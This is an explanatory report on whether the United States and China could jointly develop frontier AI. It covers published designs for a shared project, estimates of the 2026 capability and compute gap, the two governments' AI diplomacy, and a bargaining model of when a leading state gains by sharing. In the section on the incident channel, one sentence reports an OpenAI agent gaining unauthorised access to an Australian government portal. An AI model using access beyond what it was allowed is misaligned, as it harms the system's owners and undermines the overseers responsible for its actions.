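# Would rival states pool frontier AI development? The political feasibility of a joint US-China project

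## What it would mean for rival states to pool frontier AI development

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, with the best models coming from the United States and the closest competitors from China. The same model can write software, speed up scientific research and help an attacker break into a computer network, so both governments have reasons to care who has it first. Several writers have proposed that the United States and China, perhaps with other states, stop competing and develop frontier AI together. Pooling means a single project in which several states share the work, control and results.

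Whether rival states would agree to a joint project is a separate question from whether they should. The project would need the consent of the leading state, which has something to lose by sharing, and of the trailing state, which may not want to be the junior partner. Security services on both sides, the Chinese Communist Party, the companies that own the models and American voters all have some power to block it. If the states did agree, they would then have to keep their promises. Each would want assurance that the other is not secretly running a better programme, and that the country hosting the computers will not later cut off access and keep everything.

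### What there is to pool

A developer makes a frontier model by running a very large calculation, often for months, on many thousands of specialised chips. The chips and the data centres that house them are called compute. Researchers measure the calculation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The result is a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model.

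Model weights are easier to share than the compute needed to run them. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, point out that one country's use of a model doesn't limit another's and that copying a model costs nothing. A leading state could therefore let its rival catch up immediately by sharing the weights. But every running copy needs its own chips. In their example, a state with 1/10,000 of its rival's compute can run only 1/10,000 as many copies of the same model. They therefore propose that the two countries split the compute for running models roughly equally, which they call perhaps the most ambitious part of their plan.

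Compute is also the part of AI development that outsiders can see and count. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers. Proposals to limit or pool frontier AI therefore tend to focus on controlling chips. These proposals depend on compute remaining a fair guide to what a model can do, which better algorithms could undermine.

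### Steps of cooperation

Two states can cooperate on AI without sharing any of it. In rough order of how much each side gives up, the possible steps are these:

1. Dialogue. Officials meet and tell each other how they see the risks. Nobody gives up much except time.
2. An incident channel. One government can use it to warn the other that an AI system has got out of control, or that what looks like an attack is an accident. The price is admitting a failure to a rival, probably before all the facts are in.
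3. Joint safety research. Scientists from both states test models together and look for ways to keep them under control. Some know-how crosses the border with them. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, warn that a technique for building safer models could also yield much stronger ones, if somebody applied it to the largest systems.
4. Agreed limits. Both states accept a ceiling, usually on the compute that goes into training one model, and let the other side check. Each gives up speed and some secrecy about its data centres.
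5. A joint laboratory beside national ones. Both states put people, money and chips into a shared project and keep their own developers as insurance.
6. One project with exclusive rights. Members stop training frontier models anywhere else. A state that walks out later has to rebuild a programme of its own, so it gives up a good deal of independence.

The middle of this order is debatable, because a government could reasonably fear either a compute ceiling or a joint laboratory more. A ceiling would slow the leading state but expose few of its secrets, while a joint laboratory would expose its secrets but might not slow it at all.

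Agreed limits might also lead to a joint project. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines that the NATO states and China have signed a ceiling on training compute and asks when they should raise it. One possible condition is the creation of a global AI project. Developers now say they would like to go slower but cannot because others would overtake them, and a single project would remove that excuse. Finke is doubtful, however, because such a project would need a "perhaps unprecedented level of international coordination" and might become powerful relative to any one of its members. If the agreement made a particular state's membership essential, that state could also keep the ceiling in place for everybody by staying out. Finke recommends a more modest agreement with five years of limits, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for lifting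 them, and a right to withdraw at four months' notice.

### Four proposals

Published designs for shared development differ most on who should join at the start and whether anyone may build frontier AI outside the project.

The strictest proposal is MAGIC, a consortium put forward by Hausenloy and colleagues. The "AGI" in its name stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and it would work in a highly secure facility somewhere neutral, such as Singapore. A global moratorium would stop everyone else from developing AI above a compute threshold. In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute that Belfield estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year. The United States and China could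 champion the consortium together from the outset. Hausenloy and colleagues expressly leave aside whether a moratorium is politically feasible.

Goldstein and Salib propose merging a leading American AI developer with a leading Chinese one, for instance OpenAI with DeepSeek, and having both governments channel their AI investment into the joint laboratory. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. Goldstein and Salib do not call for a ban on other developers. To counter the danger of a secret national programme, they would make the joint laboratory the best in the world, so that access to its models keeps both states at the frontier. This works only while the laboratory stays ahead of anything its member states develop at home.

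Belfield dismisses a joint US-China project as "neither feasible nor desirable", mainly because of the risk of espionage and stolen models. The alternative is a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. Allies would share the cost and have a say, but Washington would probably make the decisions. The partnership would begin with a pilot and gradually absorb other projects by getting first access to the newest chips. China would stay outside, although monitoring and shared test results might reassure it about the partnership's work. Belfield ranks even this partnership among allies as less feasible than private development or a purely national project.

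In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work in progress, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a project that draws on Intelsat, the consortium through which the United States and its partners built a global satellite network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone, but major decisions, such as releasing model weights, would need two thirds of the vote and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. MacAskill leaves China out as a founder because he presumes the United States would refuse to include it. He would encourage China to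 join later, and he keeps Taiwan off the founding list to make that more likely.

The Goldstein and Salib laboratory would therefore include China from the start, and MAGIC could include it. The two designs that give most weight to what Washington would accept, MacAskill's and Belfield's, leave China out. MacAskill's reason may not last, because it is a guess about American politics, which can change. Belfield's concern about theft would remain even if relations between the two governments improved.

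### How far apart the two countries are

American companies lead, but estimates of their margin have shifted considerably during 2026. The lead looked comfortable in the spring. In April, the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed up to then.

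In mid-July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and the American reaction was close to alarm, as the title of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggests. Kimi K3 beat the newest American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding. It trailed only those two in a broader ranking by another evaluator, Artificial Analysis. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports unease in Silicon Valley and cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who wrote that a gap of six to eight months had closed to something like "a matter of weeks". Moonshot also planned to publish the model's weights, which would let any company or government run it on its own machines.

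That judgement was probably too strong. Chinese officials embraced Kimi K3 as proof of home-grown innovation, but within days Li (2026) reported in *Kimi K3 under fire, part 3* that some Chinese developers and commentators were far less convinced. Government testers at CAISI then found the model well behind in its ability to attack computer systems. They had to estimate that ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the figure for Kimi K3 is less certain than those for other models. Still, CAISI's results since early 2025 show Chinese models improving but staying below the American trend throughout, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Britain's AI Security Institute had already found that openly published models trail closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (quoted in Import AI, 2026).

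By the autumn most estimates of the American lead had settled at several months. Finke uses a figure of about seven months. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a November essay for the Hoover Institution, puts it at six to nine. In October, researchers at DeepSeek thought the lead was about three to six months and could widen to nine, according to a report in The Information summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. They feared losing the use of distillation, which means training one's own model on the outputs of a better one. American companies have policed it much more aggressively since September.

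The gap in compute is far wider. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's capacity, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about nine times. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest in China. An Epoch AI study, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), estimates that it has the equivalent of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units in satellite photographs, calculated how much heat they could remove and therefore how much power the computers could draw, and used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips were probably installed. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. Epoch AI's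 *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, which would still be far below Colossus 2's current capacity.

Two sites are limited evidence about two countries, and the uncertainty about Horinger alone is large, but chip production also suggests an American lead. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia. China's overall position is better than that ratio suggests, probably in large part because its companies have also used American chips, which they smuggled in or rented abroad. According to Parekh, Nvidia chips rented outside China were vital to training Kimi K3, the model that seemed to erase the American lead. In November the US government began to require licences for data centres in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, if they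 host advanced chips for Chinese users. If the rule holds, it will be harder for another Chinese company to repeat what Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

### Why the size of the lead matters

In a joint project, the leading state would exchange its lead for other things, such as lower risk or a say in what its rival builds. How much it gives up depends on how long the lead would have lasted. The United States would give up little if China were going to have an equal model in a few weeks anyway, but if the lead would last several years, American leaders may think they can win without a joint project.

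The size of the gap has the opposite effect on the trailing state. If China is nearly level with the United States, it can hold out for an equal place or decline to join. If it is far behind, it has more to gain from joining but less power to set the terms. A narrow gap thus makes Washington more likely to offer a share but leaves Beijing with less need for one, and there may be no gap at which both want a joint project. Finke likewise expects the incentives of states entering an agreement to depend sensitively on the distance between the leader and the next state.

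All this assumes that both states want AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, argued that China was not racing towards it. They wrote that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target and cared more about spreading AI through the economy, and that the real race was between American companies. Kimi K3 is consistent with their argument, since a private company can come close to the frontier without a state programme. If they are still right, a share in a joint AGI project may be worth less to Beijing than the project's designers suppose, and access to chips may be worth more.

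The American advantage in chips is also likely to last. Parrack argues that the main US edge is compute, more than a few months' lead in research, and that this edge will become more valuable as AI improves. With more compute, a country can have more AI researchers running experiments at once, and more AI workers in its economy and, if need be, its armed forces. If that is right, a deal to share only model weights would take a few months off the US lead but leave its main advantage intact, and Beijing would have good reason to call the deal hollow. The equal split that Goldstein and Salib want would require the United States to give up much more. Suppose the split covered all the AI compute in both countries, and the United States now has nine times as much as China. The United States would have to hand over four of every nine chips it has, or keep its own stock fixed while China's grew ninefold.

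## What the United States and China have said and agreed about AI since 2023

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep people in charge of certain military decisions. Neither has promised to share chips, models or researchers, or to accept limits on the AI it builds. Since 2023, Beijing has asked for international rules and an institution to oversee them. Washington backed non-binding principles under Joe Biden and rejected global governance of AI under Donald Trump. Since May 2026, however, it has been dealing with Beijing directly.

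### Shared principles in 2023 and 2024

Xi Jinping presented China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. The day before, the Biden administration had tightened its export controls on AI chips. In the initiative, the Chinese government called for AI to stay under human control and for the UN to discuss setting up an international institution to govern it. It also objected to exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold other countries back. Chinese officials have repeated these proposals and objections ever since, so their offers to cooperate on safety often come with a complaint about American chip controls.

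Two weeks later both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, together with 26 other countries and the European Union, at a summit hosted by Britain. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either deliberate or accidental. They promised to identify the risks they shared and to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. Each country remained free to decide what, if anything, to do about these risks at home.

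Biden and Xi met near San Francisco later that month and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, with the White House National Security Council and the State Department leading the American side. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing security risks. China seemed to see them more as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as it had with earlier climate talks. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold official talks on AI again for more than two years. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) attributes the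 stall partly to who attended, and recommends that each side pair senior officials with technical experts.

The two governments found it easier to agree at the UN. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored. Supporting the other's resolution committed each government to little, because General Assembly resolutions are recommendations and both of these left out military uses, where the rivalry is sharpest.

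Biden and Xi made the most specific promise of the Biden years in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was a sentence in each government's account of the meeting, not a signed agreement as Werbach (2025) describes it in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. Neither side offered the other any way to check compliance. Washington also gave up little, since it had made human control its own policy in 2022. Werbach doubts that either country would give up uses of AI that it values more, such as finding unknown software flaws for cyberattacks or helping spies recruit informants. The nuclear statement is consistent with that view, since it required neither country to give up anything it was known to want.

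### Rival plans in 2025

Trump returned to office in January 2025. At an AI summit in Paris the next month, China signed the closing statement and the United States did not. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, subtitled "Winning the Race". Werbach sees a real change from Biden's officials, who treated AI as a race that America could lead but might never finish, to Trump's, who treated it as a race with a winner. The earlier view had left room for working on dangers that both countries faced. Trump's officials kept some of the government's safety work but narrowed it to cybersecurity and to whether AI systems do what their makers intend. Under the plan, officials were also to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

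Three days later, Premier Li Qiang presented China's own action plan for global AI governance in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that other countries could join. The Chinese government called for countries to work together on computing infrastructure, open-source software, technical standards and safety. The United States, by contrast, mostly offered to sell other countries American technology. China was still competing, however, and Werbach quotes Xi urging the country to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI.

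In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". American officials have repeated this position several times since. It applies most directly to plans for a single world institution, and much less clearly to a deal between two governments.

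### From the Beijing summit to Xi's July speech

Direct talks became possible again when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after the visit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, named upcoming talks on "AI protocols" as one of the trip's three most important achievements, along with trade and investment. The two governments had so far agreed only to meet, but the agreement could lead to more substantial results, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter aisafetychina.

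In June Trump issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), a commentary by a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, lists their main concerns as cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, military applications and malicious use. The two documents also promote testing of frontier models and close cooperation between government and companies. They are instructions to American officials and contain no commitments to China, but they give the United States more to bring to a discussion of testing than it had a year earlier.

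Xi made safety one of four themes in a speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, urging countries to set up laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and to keep AI under human control. China also launched WAICO, the organisation Li had proposed the year before. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the conference, most of them in the Global South. Chinese state media and commentators said this was why Washington wanted talks, arguing that the Trump administration feared it was losing ground. They may be right, but the presidents had agreed on a dialogue two months before the conference.

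Xiao writes that some people in Washington see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, a group of states that the United States brought together in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other AI inputs. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia were among the first to sign the Pax Silica declaration, and all four are on MacAskill's list of founders for an international AGI project. An American-led project without China would therefore have a group of partners to start from, although Pax Silica members cooperate on supply chains and do not build models together. WAICO and Pax Silica make it easier for China and the United States to gather their own partners, but neither organisation gives the two countries anything to run jointly.

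Writing shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Xiao worried about how both governments were preparing for the talks. American officials wanted to discuss shared dangers while expanding sanctions and export controls against Chinese AI companies. Chinese officials asked for serious technical exchanges but had not said publicly what they hoped to gain, which left the Americans to propose most of the agenda.

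### The September dialogue and incident channel

Officials held the first AI talks of Trump's presidency during trade negotiations the weekend before the state visit. China's commerce ministry confirmed this on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and security officials had led the 2024 talks. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai had predicted that trade teams would take over, because they were already meeting often, and that the talks would then focus more on export controls and the governance of models. MacCarthy and Schonander would rather leave export controls out and exchange technical advice without negotiating at all. That might protect a small dialogue on safety. A joint project would need talks closer to those the Fudan commentary predicted, since the two sides could not share compute without bargaining over chips.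 But a quarrel about tariffs might then stop the AI talks as well.

Trump and Xi spoke publicly about AI at the White House on 24 September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Trump wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", apparently meaning without new restrictions. Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control.

The White House published its account of the results late the next day, and China published its own on 26 September. In nearly the same words, both governments announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two texts side by side. The American text uses the terms "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", while the official Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the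 United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The Americans expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026".

The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). If Chinese officials did agree to that, they did not use the term in their own list. The difference is harmless as long as everyone understands the American term to mean AI in general. It could cause trouble in a more detailed agreement, because researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than the best humans, and a rule limited to such AI would not cover most of today's systems.

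Neither government has defined an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security in talks before the summit. Each side would presumably have to judge for itself when one of its own failures had become dangerous to the other. One case that would test such a rule occurred in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to ChinaTechNews.com. Had the portal been Chinese, officials in Beijing might have taken the intrusion for an American attack. Xiao fears this kind of mistake because a government under pressure may have little time to tell a malfunction from an attack. Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and building a fuller crisis system from there.

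Senior officials from the two countries interpreted the agreement differently. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, said the two presidents had concluded that their countries should "leverage respective strengths rather than guard against each other". He also reported an agreement to work together against the misuse of AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Wang's phrase about strengths would allow the dialogue to develop in almost any direction, but Kratsios stressed its limits. In a post quoted by Stan, he wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

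### The Shenzhen meeting in November

Bessent described the American plans more fully in a speech on 10 November, covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Sharing testing methods would go a little beyond an exchange of views, since they are a form of know-how. But Bessent was describing what the administration expected to happen, and he told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

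A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. It is unclear whether officials held the promised November exchange as a separate session.

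In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Trump did say the two leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls them "minimum guardrails". It also reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition, and that the United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

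The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes two versions of the promise from that interview: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The second version would leave both countries free to use autonomous weapons in smaller operations, which the first might rule out. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned it. Both governments did put their 2024 nuclear promise in writing, though it covered much less.

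Britain now wants a broader agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The United States and China both belong to the G20, and Xi has repeatedly called for human control. But Stan reports that the United States had already asked the G20 not to govern AI, so it would probably resist a compact with obligations.

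### How far the commitments go

The United States and China made no legally binding commitments to each other on AI in any of these documents or meetings. The table shows the level of cooperation each document or meeting represents, from dialogue to a single joint project.

| Date | Document or meeting | Force | Step of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | China's Global AI Governance Initiative | Chinese policy | Invitation to dialogue |
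| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Political declaration | Dialogue, with a stated aim of joint safety research |
| March and July 2024 | Two UN resolutions | Recommendations | Dialogue |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | No agreed text | Dialogue |
| November 2024 | Human control of nuclear weapons | Political promise in both governments' accounts | Limit on one use, without verification |
| July 2025 | US AI Action Plan | US policy | None |
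| July 2025 | China's action plan | Chinese policy | Invitation to dialogue and technical cooperation |
| September 2025 | US speech at the UN Security Council | US policy | None; rejects central control |
| December 2025 | Pax Silica | Political declaration among US partners | None between the two rivals |
| May 2026 | Beijing summit | Political agreement to hold talks | Dialogue |
| June 2026 | US executive order and memorandum | Instructions to US agencies | None |
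| July 2026 | Xi's speech and the launch of WAICO | Chinese policy and a China-led organisation | None between the two rivals |
| September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | Political agreement, in two separate texts | Dialogue and incident channel |
| November 2026 | Human control of military decisions | Spoken account by a US official | Limit on some uses, without verification |
| November 2026 | Manchester Compact | British proposal | Dialogue and disclosure of incidents |

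The promises about nuclear weapons and military decisions represent less progress than they appear to. They restrict how armed forces may use AI, whereas a ceiling on training would restrict which models a country may build. A government could keep both promises and still race to build the best model. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected is probably more relevant to a joint project, because it would get technical staff from the two countries used to working on the same problem.

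### Whether either government has considered joint development

In the official statements described here, neither the United States nor China proposes building frontier AI together, and neither explicitly rules it out. Officials may have raised the idea privately or in a speech that drew little notice, so its absence from these statements shows only that neither government has made joint development part of its main public agenda on AI.

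A few Chinese remarks come close to the subject of joint development. In May, Guo said the two countries needed to work together "to promote the development and improve the governance of AI". A supporter of a joint laboratory could quote that or Wang's line about combining strengths, but a more ordinary explanation for both is that Chinese officials want the United States to stop restricting their companies. Asking the two countries not to "guard against each other" is a polite way to say so. Even Xiao, who argues for closer cooperation, proposes only a joint technical working group, mainly to compare ways of testing models and reporting failures, and expects the two countries to keep competing.

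A joint AI project could come up at semi-official meetings, which commit neither government. In August, Chinese officials and think tanks met American participants, including the Asia Society, in Beijing. They planned to explore collaboration in AI and other technologies, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). "Collaboration" might mean as little as a shared research paper.

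American officials have come closer to refusing a joint project. In September 2026 Kratsios repeated that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. That position would be very hard to reconcile with MAGIC, the proposed consortium with the sole right to develop advanced AI. The laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose might be easier to defend, since two governments would run it and American companies could keep building their own models. It would still conflict with the goal of winning the AI race, which the White House made official policy in 2025. The Trump administration has been willing to talk to Beijing since May, which suggests that it no longer sees all cooperation on AI as a concession. But it has so far offered warnings and testing advice, which it can give while keeping its lead.

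## When a leading state gains by sharing its lead

To join a project with China, the United States would have to share some of what keeps it ahead, but it could still be better off if racing is dangerous enough. Political scientists who study war and trade have worked out when two rivals can strike such a bargain, and why they sometimes fail even when a good one exists.

### Relative gains and the bargaining range

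A deal can benefit both states and still worry the one that gains less. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, made this point against liberal scholars who thought that international institutions could help states cooperate. No government stands above states to protect them, so a partner that grows faster today may become a threat tomorrow. Grieco therefore expected states to care about relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with a rival. Lieshout quotes Grieco's claim that a state will refuse or leave an arrangement that favours its partners, even if that means giving up "large absolute gains". An AI model that speeds up drug research in two countries may also help both their armies, and the army that was behind gains more by catching up.

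Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but showed that it matters much less when more states compete. It also matters less if the two states were not already in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Frontier AI is close to a two-state contest, which is the hard case for cooperation.

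Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why wars happen at all. War destroys lives and wealth, so there should be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. The set of such settlements is the bargaining range. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a formula for its limits. If a state would win the whole prize with probability p, and fighting destroys a fraction d of it, the state should accept any share above p(1 − d), and its rival any share above (1 − p)(1 − d). The two minimums add up to 1 − d, which leaves d, the part that fighting would have destroyed, for the two sides to divide. The formula fits an AI race if d stands for what the two states would lose on average by racing instead of pooling.

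### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the winner of an AI race gets 90 and the loser 10, while a disaster, such as a war or a loss of control over the AI, leaves both with nothing. The leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning. Without the risk of disaster, the race is worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74 to the leader and 26 to its rival. Now suppose that the risk of disaster is 10 per cent in a race and 5 per cent in a joint project, and that the joint project produces the same 100 for the two states to divide.

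The race is then worth 74 × 0.9 = 66.6 to the leader. A share of the joint project is worth 95 per cent of its face value, so the leader needs a share of at least 66.6 ÷ 0.95 = 70.1. By the same calculation, the rival needs at least 24.6. A split of 72 to 28 leaves both better off, but an even split would be worth only 47.5 to the leader, less than the race. Powell (1996) found the same pattern in war, where the temptation to use force grows with the gap between the division of benefits and the distribution of power.

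| Assumptions | Leader's minimum | Rival's minimum | Would both accept an even split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader has an 80% chance; risk is 10% in a race, 5% in a joint project | 70.1 | 24.6 | No |
| Same, but the race risk is 40% | 46.7 | 16.4 | Yes |
| Even race; risk is 10% in a race, 5% in a joint project | 47.4 | 47.4 | Yes |
| Leader has an 80% chance; risk is 10% either way | 74 | 26 | No; there is no surplus to divide |

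The position of the bargaining range depends on the size of the lead, and its width depends on the difference in risk. In the first case the range is about five points wide. If the leader keeps its 80 per cent chance of winning, the race risk has to reach about 36 per cent before it will accept an even split. If the race risk stays at 10 per cent, the leader's chance of winning has to fall to about 53 per cent. An equal partnership of the kind Goldstein and Salib propose therefore needs a leader that sees racing as very dangerous or is barely ahead.

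The range narrows further if the states care about relative gains. If each subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own, the leader's share must fall between 71.9 and 73.6. If each subtracts all of it, the range shrinks to a single point and neither state gains by agreeing. But in that case the rival would prefer a disaster to coming second, which is hard to believe of most governments.

The example also treats a disaster as only ten points worse than losing. Many people would put it much lower. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. Even so, a disaster would have to count as about −380 before the leader in the first case accepted an even split, because pooling lowers the risk by only five percentage points. Washington would have to believe both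 that a disaster would be terrible and that a joint project is much safer than a race.

The two states must also roughly agree on each side's chance of winning. In the first case, the deal fails if the leader puts its own chance at 80 per cent while the rival puts its own at 27 per cent instead of 20. Fearon describes such a disagreement before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders thought their army would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese knew more about the quality of their own forces, but the Russians had no reason to believe them, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. A government with a strong unreleased model has a similar problem, since proving how good the model is may mean revealing how it works. Outside estimates of the American lead have ranged from a few weeks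 to nine months during 2026, so Washington and Beijing could easily disagree about the odds by more than a five-point range allows.

### Why the agreed split might not last

Suppose the two governments settle on a 72 to 28 split. Once the rival has the leader's models and methods, it would do much better in a race than before, so it can threaten to leave unless it gets a larger share. The leader will foresee this and cannot trust the rival to keep the deal after power has shifted, so the deal fails even though both sides prefer it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

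Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise not to shoot. People who deal with each other repeatedly often cooperate because each can punish the other for cheating, but a gunslinger who is betrayed would be dead and unable to retaliate. A decisive lead in AI would create the same problem if it left the other state unable to respond.

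Promises can also fail when neither side is treacherous. In Fearon's account of 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it force concessions from them in the Balkans, even if it never attacked them. Russia could have promised restraint, but it would have had little reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the general problem, in which both states would like the rising one to give a guarantee but know it will be worthless once that state is dominant.

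Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the surplus from agreeing. If both states care about the future nearly as much as the present, this happens when Δ(1 − d) is greater than d, where Δ is the change in a state's prospects. In the first case of the example, d is about 0.053, so the deal can survive a shift of up to 5.6 points. If sharing made the race even, the leader's prospects would fall by 24 points, from 74 to 50. The rival would then refuse anything below 47.4, so the leader could count on keeping at most 52.6. That is less than the 70.1 it needs, so it would do better to race at once.

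The higher the race risk, the less the leader loses by giving up its lead. At a 40 per cent risk, the rival would settle for as little as 31.6 even after it had caught up, leaving the leader as much as 68.4. On these numbers, once the race risk passes about 23 per cent, the leader can give up its whole advantage without ending up worse off, provided the bargaining afterwards still goes in its favour.

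The United States could also share only its model weights and keep its advantage in compute. Sharing would then do less damage to its prospects in a later race, and China would have less scope to renegotiate the deal. The equal split of compute that Goldstein and Salib want might make a joint project fairer, but it would also remove the US advantage that protects an uneven bargain from renegotiation.

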